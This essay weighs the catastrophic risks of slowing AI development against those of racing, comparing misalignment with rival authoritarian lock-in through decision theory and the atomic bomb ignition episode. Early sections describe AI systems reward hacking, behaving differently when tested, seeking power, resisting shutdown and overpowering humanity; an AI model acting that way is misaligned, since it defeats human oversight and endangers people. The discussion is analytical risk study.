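# Misalignment or a Rival's AGI: Weighing the Catastrophes on Both Sides of AI Restraint

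## The two kinds of catastrophe and the argument about them

AI may soon match the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and people who study its dangers disagree about how fast to build it. Some want to slow or stop work on more capable systems, because a system that escaped human control could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Others answer that slowing down could also lead to disaster. A dictatorship might build the technology first, the great powers might fight over it, or enforcing a halt might produce a tyranny. Because both sides want to avoid catastrophe, that goal alone may not be enough to decide between them.

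Restraint here means any deliberate slowing, limiting or halting of the development of more capable AI, by one company, one country or many. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Writers differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires that it do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, instead uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies.

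Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It might follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research can help build its successor, which then does the research even better. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the work coding agents already do for AI engineers.

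### How misalignment could end in disaster

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by programming its goals directly. Training adjusts the system to earn more reward, but reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find ways of earning it that nobody intended. Trainers also can't easily tell why a system behaves well, since many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, adds in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes, that trainers who are mistaken about a question will reward wrong answers to it, and so train deception without meaning to.

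A system with an unintended aim would have reason to gather power and resist shutdown, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and influence, and the system can't reach it once switched off. It would also have reason to behave well until it could resist successfully. Rendall and colleagues note that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. They also cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI agents already break rules in pursuit of reward.

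The argument also requires that AI be capable of defeating humanity. Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, describes how a superintelligence could break into software across the world, manipulate people, and design cheap weapons that overpower armies. He doubts that superintelligence is necessary. Once companies have put systems of roughly human ability to work throughout the economy, those systems could copy themselves until they outnumbered people or controlled more resources. He leaves open whether humans would then die or merely lose any say in what happens. Even a system with no hostility toward humans might consume what they need to live.

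Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that nobody can be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### The rival worst cases

A rival worst case is a catastrophe that restraint is said to make more likely. People most often cite the possibility that an authoritarian state, usually China in these discussions, reaches AGI first and never gives up the power it gains.

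Part of this fear concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning before arguing against it. AGI would automate most labour, including research, and the resulting jump in wealth and technology would bring military superiority. Even a short lead might be enough, because if AI can compress hundreds of years of scientific progress into a few months, as Karnofsky thinks possible, a country a few months ahead would in effect be centuries ahead.

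*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for such a military advantage. First, capability has to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Second, the jump has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not yet defenseless.

The rest of the fear concerns lock-in, in which a political order or a set of values becomes so entrenched that it can no longer change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define it by probability. Before lock-in, it is notably uncertain how some important feature of the long-run future will turn out, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real chance. They prefer this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which key aspects of a civilisation become almost impossible to change, because Ord's requires specifying who would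 make the changes and what options they have.

Past tyrannies fell to foreign armies or rebellion, or changed course after a leader died. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove these causes of collapse and change. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI officials would not age, and the regime could keep spare copies of them. Loyal AI systems would far outnumber the population and could watch for revolt at little cost. Such a regime might last millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is, and the historical evidence is mixed. They report Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

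A large lead could also start a war. States have sometimes launched preventive attacks because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman imagine strikes on data centres and chip factories, by cyberattack, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. A country that slows down alone may fall behind and be tempted to strike while it still can.

In Perry World House's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps describes another way restraint could lead to war. She sees much of the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may miscalculate, and therefore sees a case for getting through it faster. Miles Brundage argues against haste in the same collection because it drives developers to cut corners and invites accidents, misuse and violent conflict.

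The last worst case comes from enforcement. To stop everyone from building AGI, governments would have to monitor chips and data centres. They might have to monitor much more over time, since Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. An authority able to inspect and shut down computing everywhere could use that power for other purposes. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from an online debate about pausing AI, warns that enforcing a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe".

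### The argument in premises

Catastrophe-based precaution is the rule that people should restrict an activity that might cause a catastrophe, even without proof that it will. The argument against relying on this rule for AI is as follows.

1. People should avoid actions that might cause a catastrophe.
2. Building AGI fast might cause one, through misalignment.
3. Restraint might cause one too, through any of the rival worst cases.
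4. So precaution condemns both courses and selects neither.

The conclusion follows only if the rule applies to any possible catastrophe, regardless of how probable or how bad it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. All the cases above could meet that definition, yet they differ enormously. A defender of precaution can therefore give up the crude version of premise 1 and use one of several decision rules to compare the two sides. The disagreement is then about probability, severity and cause.

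On premise 2, the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that humans cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. Amodei takes the risks seriously but wants stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before governments take drastic action.

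The probability of authoritarian lock-in is no easier to establish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first brings dominance. If AI progress were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive edge over one at level 29. Keeping a wide gap is hard because rivals can steal a model, imitate it by training on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre. The two catastrophes are also partly alternatives, because a dictator who wants to rule through AI indefinitely needs AI that obeys. The worse the prospects for alignment, the less likely a lasting human dictatorship becomes and the more likely it is that no human controls the AI.

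Severity matters as well as probability, because one outcome may be worse than the other. In a hypothetical example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. Given these odds, a government that considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as extinction will build, but one that considers extinction far worse may well not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, thinks it is enormously important who leads on AI, but fears that people overrate the question, partly because beating the bad guys is more stirring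 than avoiding sloppy engineering.

The dispute I find hardest to dismiss

 concerns cause: whether restraint really raises the rival risks above what speed would bring. War and tyranny appear on both sides of the ledger. A country that races gives its rivals the same motive for preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who control it similar power at home, so that an American victory could end American democracy. Their objection to racing grants its main assumption. If superintelligence can defeat a superpower, then losing control of it is as dangerous as losing to the country that has it, and the sudden leap in capability that would create such an advantage leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.

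It also matters whether the rival is racing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they warn that talk of a race could start one.

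### Restraint by one side and restraint by all

Premise 3 is strongest when one country stops and the others carry on. The country that stops hands over the lead, and the danger of misalignment remains because a rival may build the system that escapes control. But if all the leading countries slow down together and can check on one another, none gains a lead to exploit or to fight over.

Whether a state does better by racing can depend on which of two game theory models fits its situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this model to represent the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma fits better: each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The numbers below are the payoffs to one state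 in each model; only their order within a column matters.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The models differ in how they rank the first two rows. If winning alone is worth more than shared restraint, each side is always tempted to cheat on an agreement. If winning alone means risking war, loss of control and a coup at home, that temptation disappears, but each side still needs assurance that the other will hold back. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in both columns, so those who see the situation as a trust dilemma still want verification. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to provide it because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is a weak point in their argument,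 since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public.

Most prominent advocates of a pause ask for the mutual kind. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral halt. It includes real statements from the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not want any country to stop alone and fall behind. Even a mutual pause does not fully answer premise 3, because a signatory might cheat in secret. Stricter inspections would help prevent cheating, but they would also give more reason to fear that enforcement could lead to tyranny.

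In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on the United States and China to pace AI development, but neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping seemed interested, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

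## Rules for choosing when both options can end in catastrophe

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about safeguards that might themselves cause disaster, mostly in the context of climate change, genetically modified crops and nuclear weapons. Much of this debate concerns the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it real.

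The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. Under the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that a government could comply while taking no precautions, as long as it gave a different reason. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, officials and activists drew up in 1998, is stricter and requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.

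### Manson's catastrophe principle

According to Turner and Hartzell, the philosopher Neil Manson found in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a damage condition, which names the harm to avoid; a knowledge condition, which sets how much people must know about whether the activity causes that harm; and a remedy, which can be anything from a ban to research on alternatives. Filling in these parts differently produces very different rules. One rule could require a halt to any AI project that might conceivably cause extinction, while another could require only extra tests for a model that has deceived its testers.

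Manson criticized the version that combines the gravest damage with the weakest knowledge. Under this "catastrophe principle", people should take precautions against any activity that might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. He objected that it fails in the same way as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that anyone unsure about God should try to believe, because believing requires little sacrifice and might bring eternal bliss. Critics usually reply that other gods are possible too, and one of them might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believed out of prudence. The bare possibility of damnation is therefore as good a reason not to believe as it is to believe.

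A safeguard against one catastrophe might also cause another. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) repeats Manson's example, in which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably lead to a worldwide depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war.

Rendall traces the problem to treating extinction as an infinite loss. The expected loss from an option is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If the loss is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as an even one. There is then no reason to prefer a policy that makes extinction less likely unless it removes the risk entirely. Rendall argues that extinction would be a vast but finite loss. On that view, probabilities matter, and a government can justify cutting emissions because runaway warming is a much more likely route to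 permanent ruin than a depression that ends in nuclear war.

This works well for climate change because the evidence is lopsided. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and no comparable mechanism links emissions cuts to nuclear war. AI restraint is a harder case because if one country stops and its rival continues, the rival can get ahead without an unlikely chain of events. It is much less clear whether the rival could then dominate everyone permanently.

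The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized the objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that the strong form of the principle would forbid "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each creates some risk to health or the environment. He concluded that many people still find the principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, often forget to ask how likely a terrible outcome is once they have pictured it, and overlook what a regulation does elsewhere.

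*Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) observes that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to fear war more than they feared the Soviets, while supporters tended to fear the Soviets more. Each group tried to spread its own fear and calm the other's. Precaution likewise gives a clear answer to someone who thinks only about misalignment or only about China.

Turner and Hartzell accept Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle, but they doubt that anyone can meet his challenge to write a better version with clearly defined terms. They suspect the principle is plausible only while it stays vague. The obvious repair is to require some evidence of danger before the principle applies. But if the standard of evidence is too high, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for, and if the standard is low, the principle applies when people understand too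 little about cause and effect to tell which remedy would work.

Someone who knows only that misalignment is possible cannot tell whether a two-year pause would reduce the danger or just let a less careful developer catch up.

### Maximin

Another rule, maximin, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers it for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B is the maximin choice, which seems sensible if the odds are completely unknown.

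Maximin is much less attractive as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin gives up the chance of 15 to guarantee at least 6 rather than 5.

Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people use maximin only when four conditions hold. He took the first three from John Rawls's theory of justice.

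1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The choosers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

AI arguably meets Gardiner's conditions about probabilities, unacceptable outcomes and realistic threats. The condition of a guaranteed minimum is harder to meet, because a country that holds back alone can't guarantee an acceptable result while its rival continues. People also care a good deal about the gains, and Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. Gardiner's rule therefore probably doesn't apply to unilateral restraint, and those who want to use it for a treaty would have to show that the treaty itself is safe.

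Critics object that the rule is trivial even when the conditions do hold. Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that many other decision rules also recommend a precaution that is sure to prevent catastrophe and has little downside. Such cases therefore give little help with harder ones, where the rules disagree.

Maximin can even conflict with minimax regret, another rule that some writers call precautionary. Under minimax regret, the chooser works out how far each option could fall short of the best result possible in the same circumstances, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dying lake. Iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might be useless, and it will certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Maximin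 favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is then −12, whereas a treated lake that dies anyway gives −17. Minimax regret favours treatment, because leaving the lake alone falls 7 short if treatment would have worked, while treating it falls only 5 short if treatment proves unnecessary or useless.

Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cost a great deal. He sees serious problems with it when the precaution imposes high costs, gives up very large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own.

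Still, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions. That is reasonable if the excess only wastes money and effort, but much harder to accept if a precaution might hand lasting control of the world to a dictator.

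### Steel's consistency test

Daniel Steel tries to defend precaution without limiting it to the easy cases. He first rejects a common proposal to exclude far-fetched dangers by applying the rule only above some minimum standard of evidence. He argues that the rule still contradicts itself whenever the harms of the precaution meet the same standard.

Steel's alternative begins with Manson's three parts. Filling them in produces a particular version of the rule. Steel requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it, which he calls consistency. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, people should prefer the less costly ones.

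Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how this works for climate change. Steel regards unchecked warming as potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which is expensive but not catastrophic. A rule against catastrophe can therefore justify the tax without also prohibiting it.

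When applied to AI, the catastrophe principle fails Steel's test because it forbids both racing and restraint. Narrower rules can pass. Suppose a government rejects any policy that makes human extinction substantially more likely than an available alternative would. If racing is more likely to lead to extinction, this rule forbids racing and permits restraint. The same rule applied to permanent dictatorship instead of extinction may forbid restraint and permit racing. Both rules are consistent, so both pass the test even if they forbid opposite policies.

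Turner and Hartzell discuss a smaller-scale version of the same problem. Genetically modified crops might relieve hunger but threaten the environment, so a rule that protects health and a rule that protects the environment can give opposite advice. They suggest ranking the aims as one possibility. In his review of Steel's book, Manson asks how anyone can compare a health catastrophe with an economic one when the book never defines "catastrophe". Choosing between a rule against extinction and a rule against dictatorship requires the same kind of comparison, and it also depends on how much each policy changes the odds of each outcome.

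### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Gregory Kavka considered nearly the same problem in 1980. A superpower could keep its nuclear deterrent and run a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, or give it up and run a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka argued that neither maximin nor the usual method of multiplying probabilities by values was very plausible for such a choice.

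Kavka assumed that the chooser has no reliable figures for how bad or how likely the disasters are, but can confidently rank them. In that case, as McMahan quotes him, "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", meaning the total chance of any disaster. Kavka used this disaster avoidance principle to defend deterrence, even though deterrence made the worse disaster more likely.

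McMahan replied that ranking the probabilities may not be enough to show which option has the smaller total probability of disaster. Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament. But either disaster was possible under either policy. If an armed America was more likely to suffer domination than a disarmed America was to suffer nuclear war, the two comparisons favor different options, and nobody can tell which total is smaller without rough estimates of the probabilities.

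McMahan preferred a rule that takes severity into account. Under this rule, a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease and no other harm outweighs the benefit. He used the rule to argue that unilateral nuclear disarmament was preferable to the deterrence policy of the time, though perhaps not the best policy available.

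In *Immoral Risks*, Douglas Lackey (1985) recalls his earlier estimate that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If lives are what mainly matters, deterrence is better only if the one-sided attack is more than fifteen times as likely as the two-sided war. Lackey did not believe that it was. To reach this conclusion, he had to judge only the ratio of the two probabilities, not their exact values.

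### An illustrative calculation

The same method works for AI. The numbers here are invented to show how the rules behave, and nobody should read them as estimates.

| Outcome | If the country races | If it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment causes extinction | 20% | 12% |
| Authoritarian lock-in | 5% | 15% |
| Either catastrophe | 25% | 27% |

Treat the two catastrophes as strict alternatives, so that only one of them can happen. Count extinction as a loss of 1 and lock-in as a loss of *d*. If *d* is 0.5, lock-in is half as bad as extinction, and if *d* is above 1, it is worse. Leave out all other costs and benefits. The expected losses are then:

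- Racing: 0.20 + 0.05*d*
- Restraint: 0.12 + 0.15*d*

Restraint removes 8 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 10 points of lock-in risk, so it has the lower expected loss when 0.10*d* is less than 0.08, that is, when *d* is below 0.8. With *d* at 0.5, the expected loss is 0.225 for racing and 0.195 for restraint. With *d* at 1, it is 0.25 for racing and 0.27 for restraint.

Two people can therefore agree on every probability in the table and still choose differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory, which would favour restraint here if it is more than a fifth worse.

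Maximin does not favor either option, because extinction is the worst outcome and both options could lead to it. The same would be true if lock-in were worse than extinction, since both could lead to lock-in too. The fall from 20 percent to 12 makes no difference, because maximin ignores probabilities.

Minimax regret also ends in a tie, because the greatest possible regret is the same for racing and restraint. Either choice might end in the destruction of a world that the other would have saved, whether racing causes it directly or restraint lets a careless rival cause it.

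Kavka's rule favours racing, because its total chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, against 27 percent for restraint. It would do so even if lock-in were only a hundredth as bad as extinction. But the example gives the chooser more information than Kavka assumed. Someone who knew only the order of the four separate probabilities could not tell which option had the lower total. Raising the chance of misalignment under racing from 20 to 23 percent, for example, would leave the order unchanged but bring racing's total to 28 percent, and Kavka's rule would then favour restraint. Someone who is confident in the totals of 25 and 27 percent knows a good deal about how likely the catastrophes are, and so has less reason to ignore what is known about how bad they would be.

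Under McMahan's rule, restraint wins if lock-in is significantly less bad than extinction and a 10-point increase in the probability of lock-in is not significantly greater than an 8-point decrease in the probability of extinction. With these probabilities, the break-even value implies that "significantly less bad" must mean at least a fifth less bad.

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when people can give a range for a quantity but can't say where in that range it falls. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, so a precise figure isn't essential.

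Suppose that restraint removes between 5 and 10 points of extinction risk and adds between 5 and 12 points of lock-in risk. The break-even value of *d* then lies between 5/12, or about 0.42, and 10/5, which is 2. Anyone who thinks lock-in is less than two-fifths as bad as extinction should favour restraint throughout that range, anyone who thinks it is more than twice as bad should favour racing, and anyone in between needs better estimates of the risks to decide.

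The starting level of risk also matters. McMahan noted that if nuclear war was already very unlikely under deterrence, disarmament could not make it much less likely. Similarly, if racing carried only a 3 percent chance of extinction, restraint could remove at most 3 percentage points. If restraint still added 10 points of lock-in risk, it would be better only if *d* were below 0.3.

### When the rival's system escapes control

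The 12 percent chance of misalignment under restraint covers every system anyone builds, including the rival's. Suppose one country restrains alone, and 8 of the 12 points come from its rival's system and 4 from its own slower project. If the rival is more careless than expected and its share rises to 12 points, the total becomes 16 percent. Restraint then removes only 4 points of extinction risk, and the break-even value of *d* drops to 0.4. If the total reached 20 percent, restraint would remove none of the risk, and racing would be better for any *d* above zero.

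This gives people who fear misalignment a reason to race, because they may trust themselves to build a dangerous system more carefully than their rival would. The calculation slightly understates the risk from racing by holding it at 20 percent, since a careless rival might still win the race. That figure should rise too, but by less than the figure for restraint, provided that racing makes the rival less likely to finish first.

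A rival that loses control of its AI can't use it to rule the world, so the extra 4 points of misalignment risk might lower the risk of lock-in from 15 percent to 11. Restraint would then remove 4 points of extinction risk and add 6 points of lock-in risk, for a break-even value of about 0.67. That still helps the case for racing, but less than before. Kavka's total would stay the same, because his rule counts all disasters equally.

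The reasoning changes if the rival restrains too. An agreement that slows both countries also slows the careless project, so the rival's carelessness becomes a reason to want the agreement. Suppose mutual restraint lowers the risk of misalignment to 8 percent and the risk of lock-in is also 8 percent, allowing for cheating and abuses of enforcement. Compared with racing, restraint then removes 12 points of extinction risk and adds 3 points of lock-in risk, so racing is better only if lock-in is more than four times as bad as extinction. If the rival's carelessness raised the risk of misalignment under racing to 24 percent, lock-in would have to be more than five times as bad.

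| Illustrative case | Extinction risk removed | Lock-in risk added | Restraint is better if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 points | 10 points | 0.8 |
| Unilateral restraint, more careless rival | 4 points | 10 points | 0.4 |
| The same, with fewer successful dictatorships | 4 points | 6 points | 0.67 |
| Mutual restraint | 12 points | 3 points | 4 |
| Mutual restraint with an even chance of collapse | 10 points | 6.5 points | 1.5 |

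The last row is the average of mutual restraint and the original example, as if the rival had an even chance of abandoning the agreement while the first country kept to it. This probably overstates the danger, since a country that detected the breach could start building again. But it shows how much depends on verification. A person might reasonably support a treaty but oppose stopping alone, without changing their view of dictatorship.

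### Reversibility

Precautionary rules often single out irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration names it alongside serious harm, and Steel treats it as a warning to deliberate carefully before going ahead. In his review, Manson complains that Steel uses "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to repair, without saying how long is too long. The distinction could decide the AI example, because extinction is permanent but some dictatorships that people count as locked in might eventually fall. Suppose a truly permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, so that *d* is 1 and racing wins. If half of the regimes counted as locked in would eventually fall, and each of those would be only a fifth as bad as extinction, the average value of *d* is 0.6 and restraint wins.

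Policies also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A government can end a pause that proves unnecessary, but it may be unable to recall a superintelligence that has escaped control. Sunstein observes that waiting can turn uncertainty into measurable risk, which sometimes favours delay. He adds that delay has drawbacks too, and that the same lack of information makes them hard to estimate. One drawback for AI is that a country that pauses can resume work whenever it likes but may not regain the lead it gave up.

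Some theorists doubt that any precautionary rule can improve on weighing risks against benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that such a rule needs a proviso that some catastrophic risk is acceptable, because otherwise even a tiny increase in that risk could outweigh any benefit. But adding the proviso makes the rule violate a condition that any good method of choosing between risky policies should satisfy. The paper proves this for two kinds of proviso, given certain technical assumptions, and its argument does not apply to some interpretations of precaution.

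Restraint can also end in catastrophe, and this defeats any argument for restraint that rests only on the possibility of catastrophe. It does not refute the claim that restraint would make extinction much less likely and dictatorship only slightly more likely, or the claim that a dictatorship would probably end one day. Those claims may be wrong, but an advocate of speed has to answer them with claims about probability, severity and reversibility.

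## The atomic bomb: ending the world or losing to a tyrant

In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project faced both kinds of catastrophe. Many had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first. If the Americans didn't build one, Hitler might be the only leader who had it. But that summer one of the physicists, Edward Teller, realized that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone.

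An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion, which joins light nuclei, can release far more, but it needs enormous heat. Teller was studying whether a fission bomb could supply that heat to a tank of heavy hydrogen. He then asked whether the bomb might also fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. If each fusion released enough energy to cause another, the reaction would spread around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that a secret German bomb could have started the same reaction.

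### Compton's threshold

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Describing their meeting in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The two men agreed that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea.

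The famous number comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck wrote three years later for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck, who said she had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Historians and physicists have good reason to doubt this. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who ran the theory division at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe added that Compton never saw the calculations and was still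 worried in 1959. The remark about Nazi slavery is Compton's own, though he published it fourteen years after the event. Buck is the source for the threshold, and people still misquote it. Horgan, for example, gives it as one in three million.

If Compton did hold that view, he was treating extinction as far worse than Nazi domination. Suppose that giving up the bomb would have raised the chance of Nazi domination by 10 percentage points. Someone who would still give it up rather than accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of extinction is treating extinction as about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi domination. If the added chance of domination was only 1 point, the ratio is still about 3,300. A person could defend such a ratio by counting everyone who might live in the future, but few people who quote the threshold seem to have that in mind.

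Compton's comparison also assumes that a world without an American bomb would survive. If the air could burn, and Germany was building a bomb, American restraint would have left humanity exposed to both dangers. It might have made more sense to tell the Germans about the physics, since Hitler didn't want to burn the planet either. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the earth into a star. Ball doubts that this concern is why Germany never pursued a bomb seriously.

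### What the physicists calculated

Bethe disbelieved Teller's idea from the start and soon found unjustified assumptions in his figures. The fullest surviving account of the argument is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. It may therefore not match the wartime reasoning exactly.

They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast radiation would cool it. If heating outpaced cooling at some temperature that a bomb could produce, the reaction might spread. Otherwise, it would die out.

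The three physicists used worst-case assumptions to estimate the heating. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they carry the same electric charge, and even fast ones usually bounce apart. The physicists assumed that every collision violent enough to overcome this repulsion would end in fusion. They also assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought at all common.

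The cooling follows from well-understood physics. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and can't heat more nitrogen.

The losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, says the physicists found that minimum a bit uncomfortable given the uncertainties. But the margin was that narrow only at around 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air.

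A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because in a smaller one the fast particles from each fusion would escape before heating anything. Even if all of the bomb's energy went into the air, heating that much would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, a process called inverse Compton scattering.

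Later checks reached the same conclusion. Wellerstein reports that another group reworked the problem from first principles in 1951, at Teller's request. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and a bomb larger than anyone could imagine building.

A calculation could settle whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere because the question was so narrow. The physicists knew which nuclei were in the air and how electric charges behave, and nitrogen behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Where they lacked a measurement, they could assume a value worse than the true one and still show that the reaction would die out.

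"Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", Bethe said. He was right that the bomb would not ignite the air, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead also had to allow for a mistake in the calculation. Ord compares that calculation with the one for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form did, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. The scientists had worked longer on the Castle Bravo prediction than on the ignition calculation, and they knew more about fusion by then.

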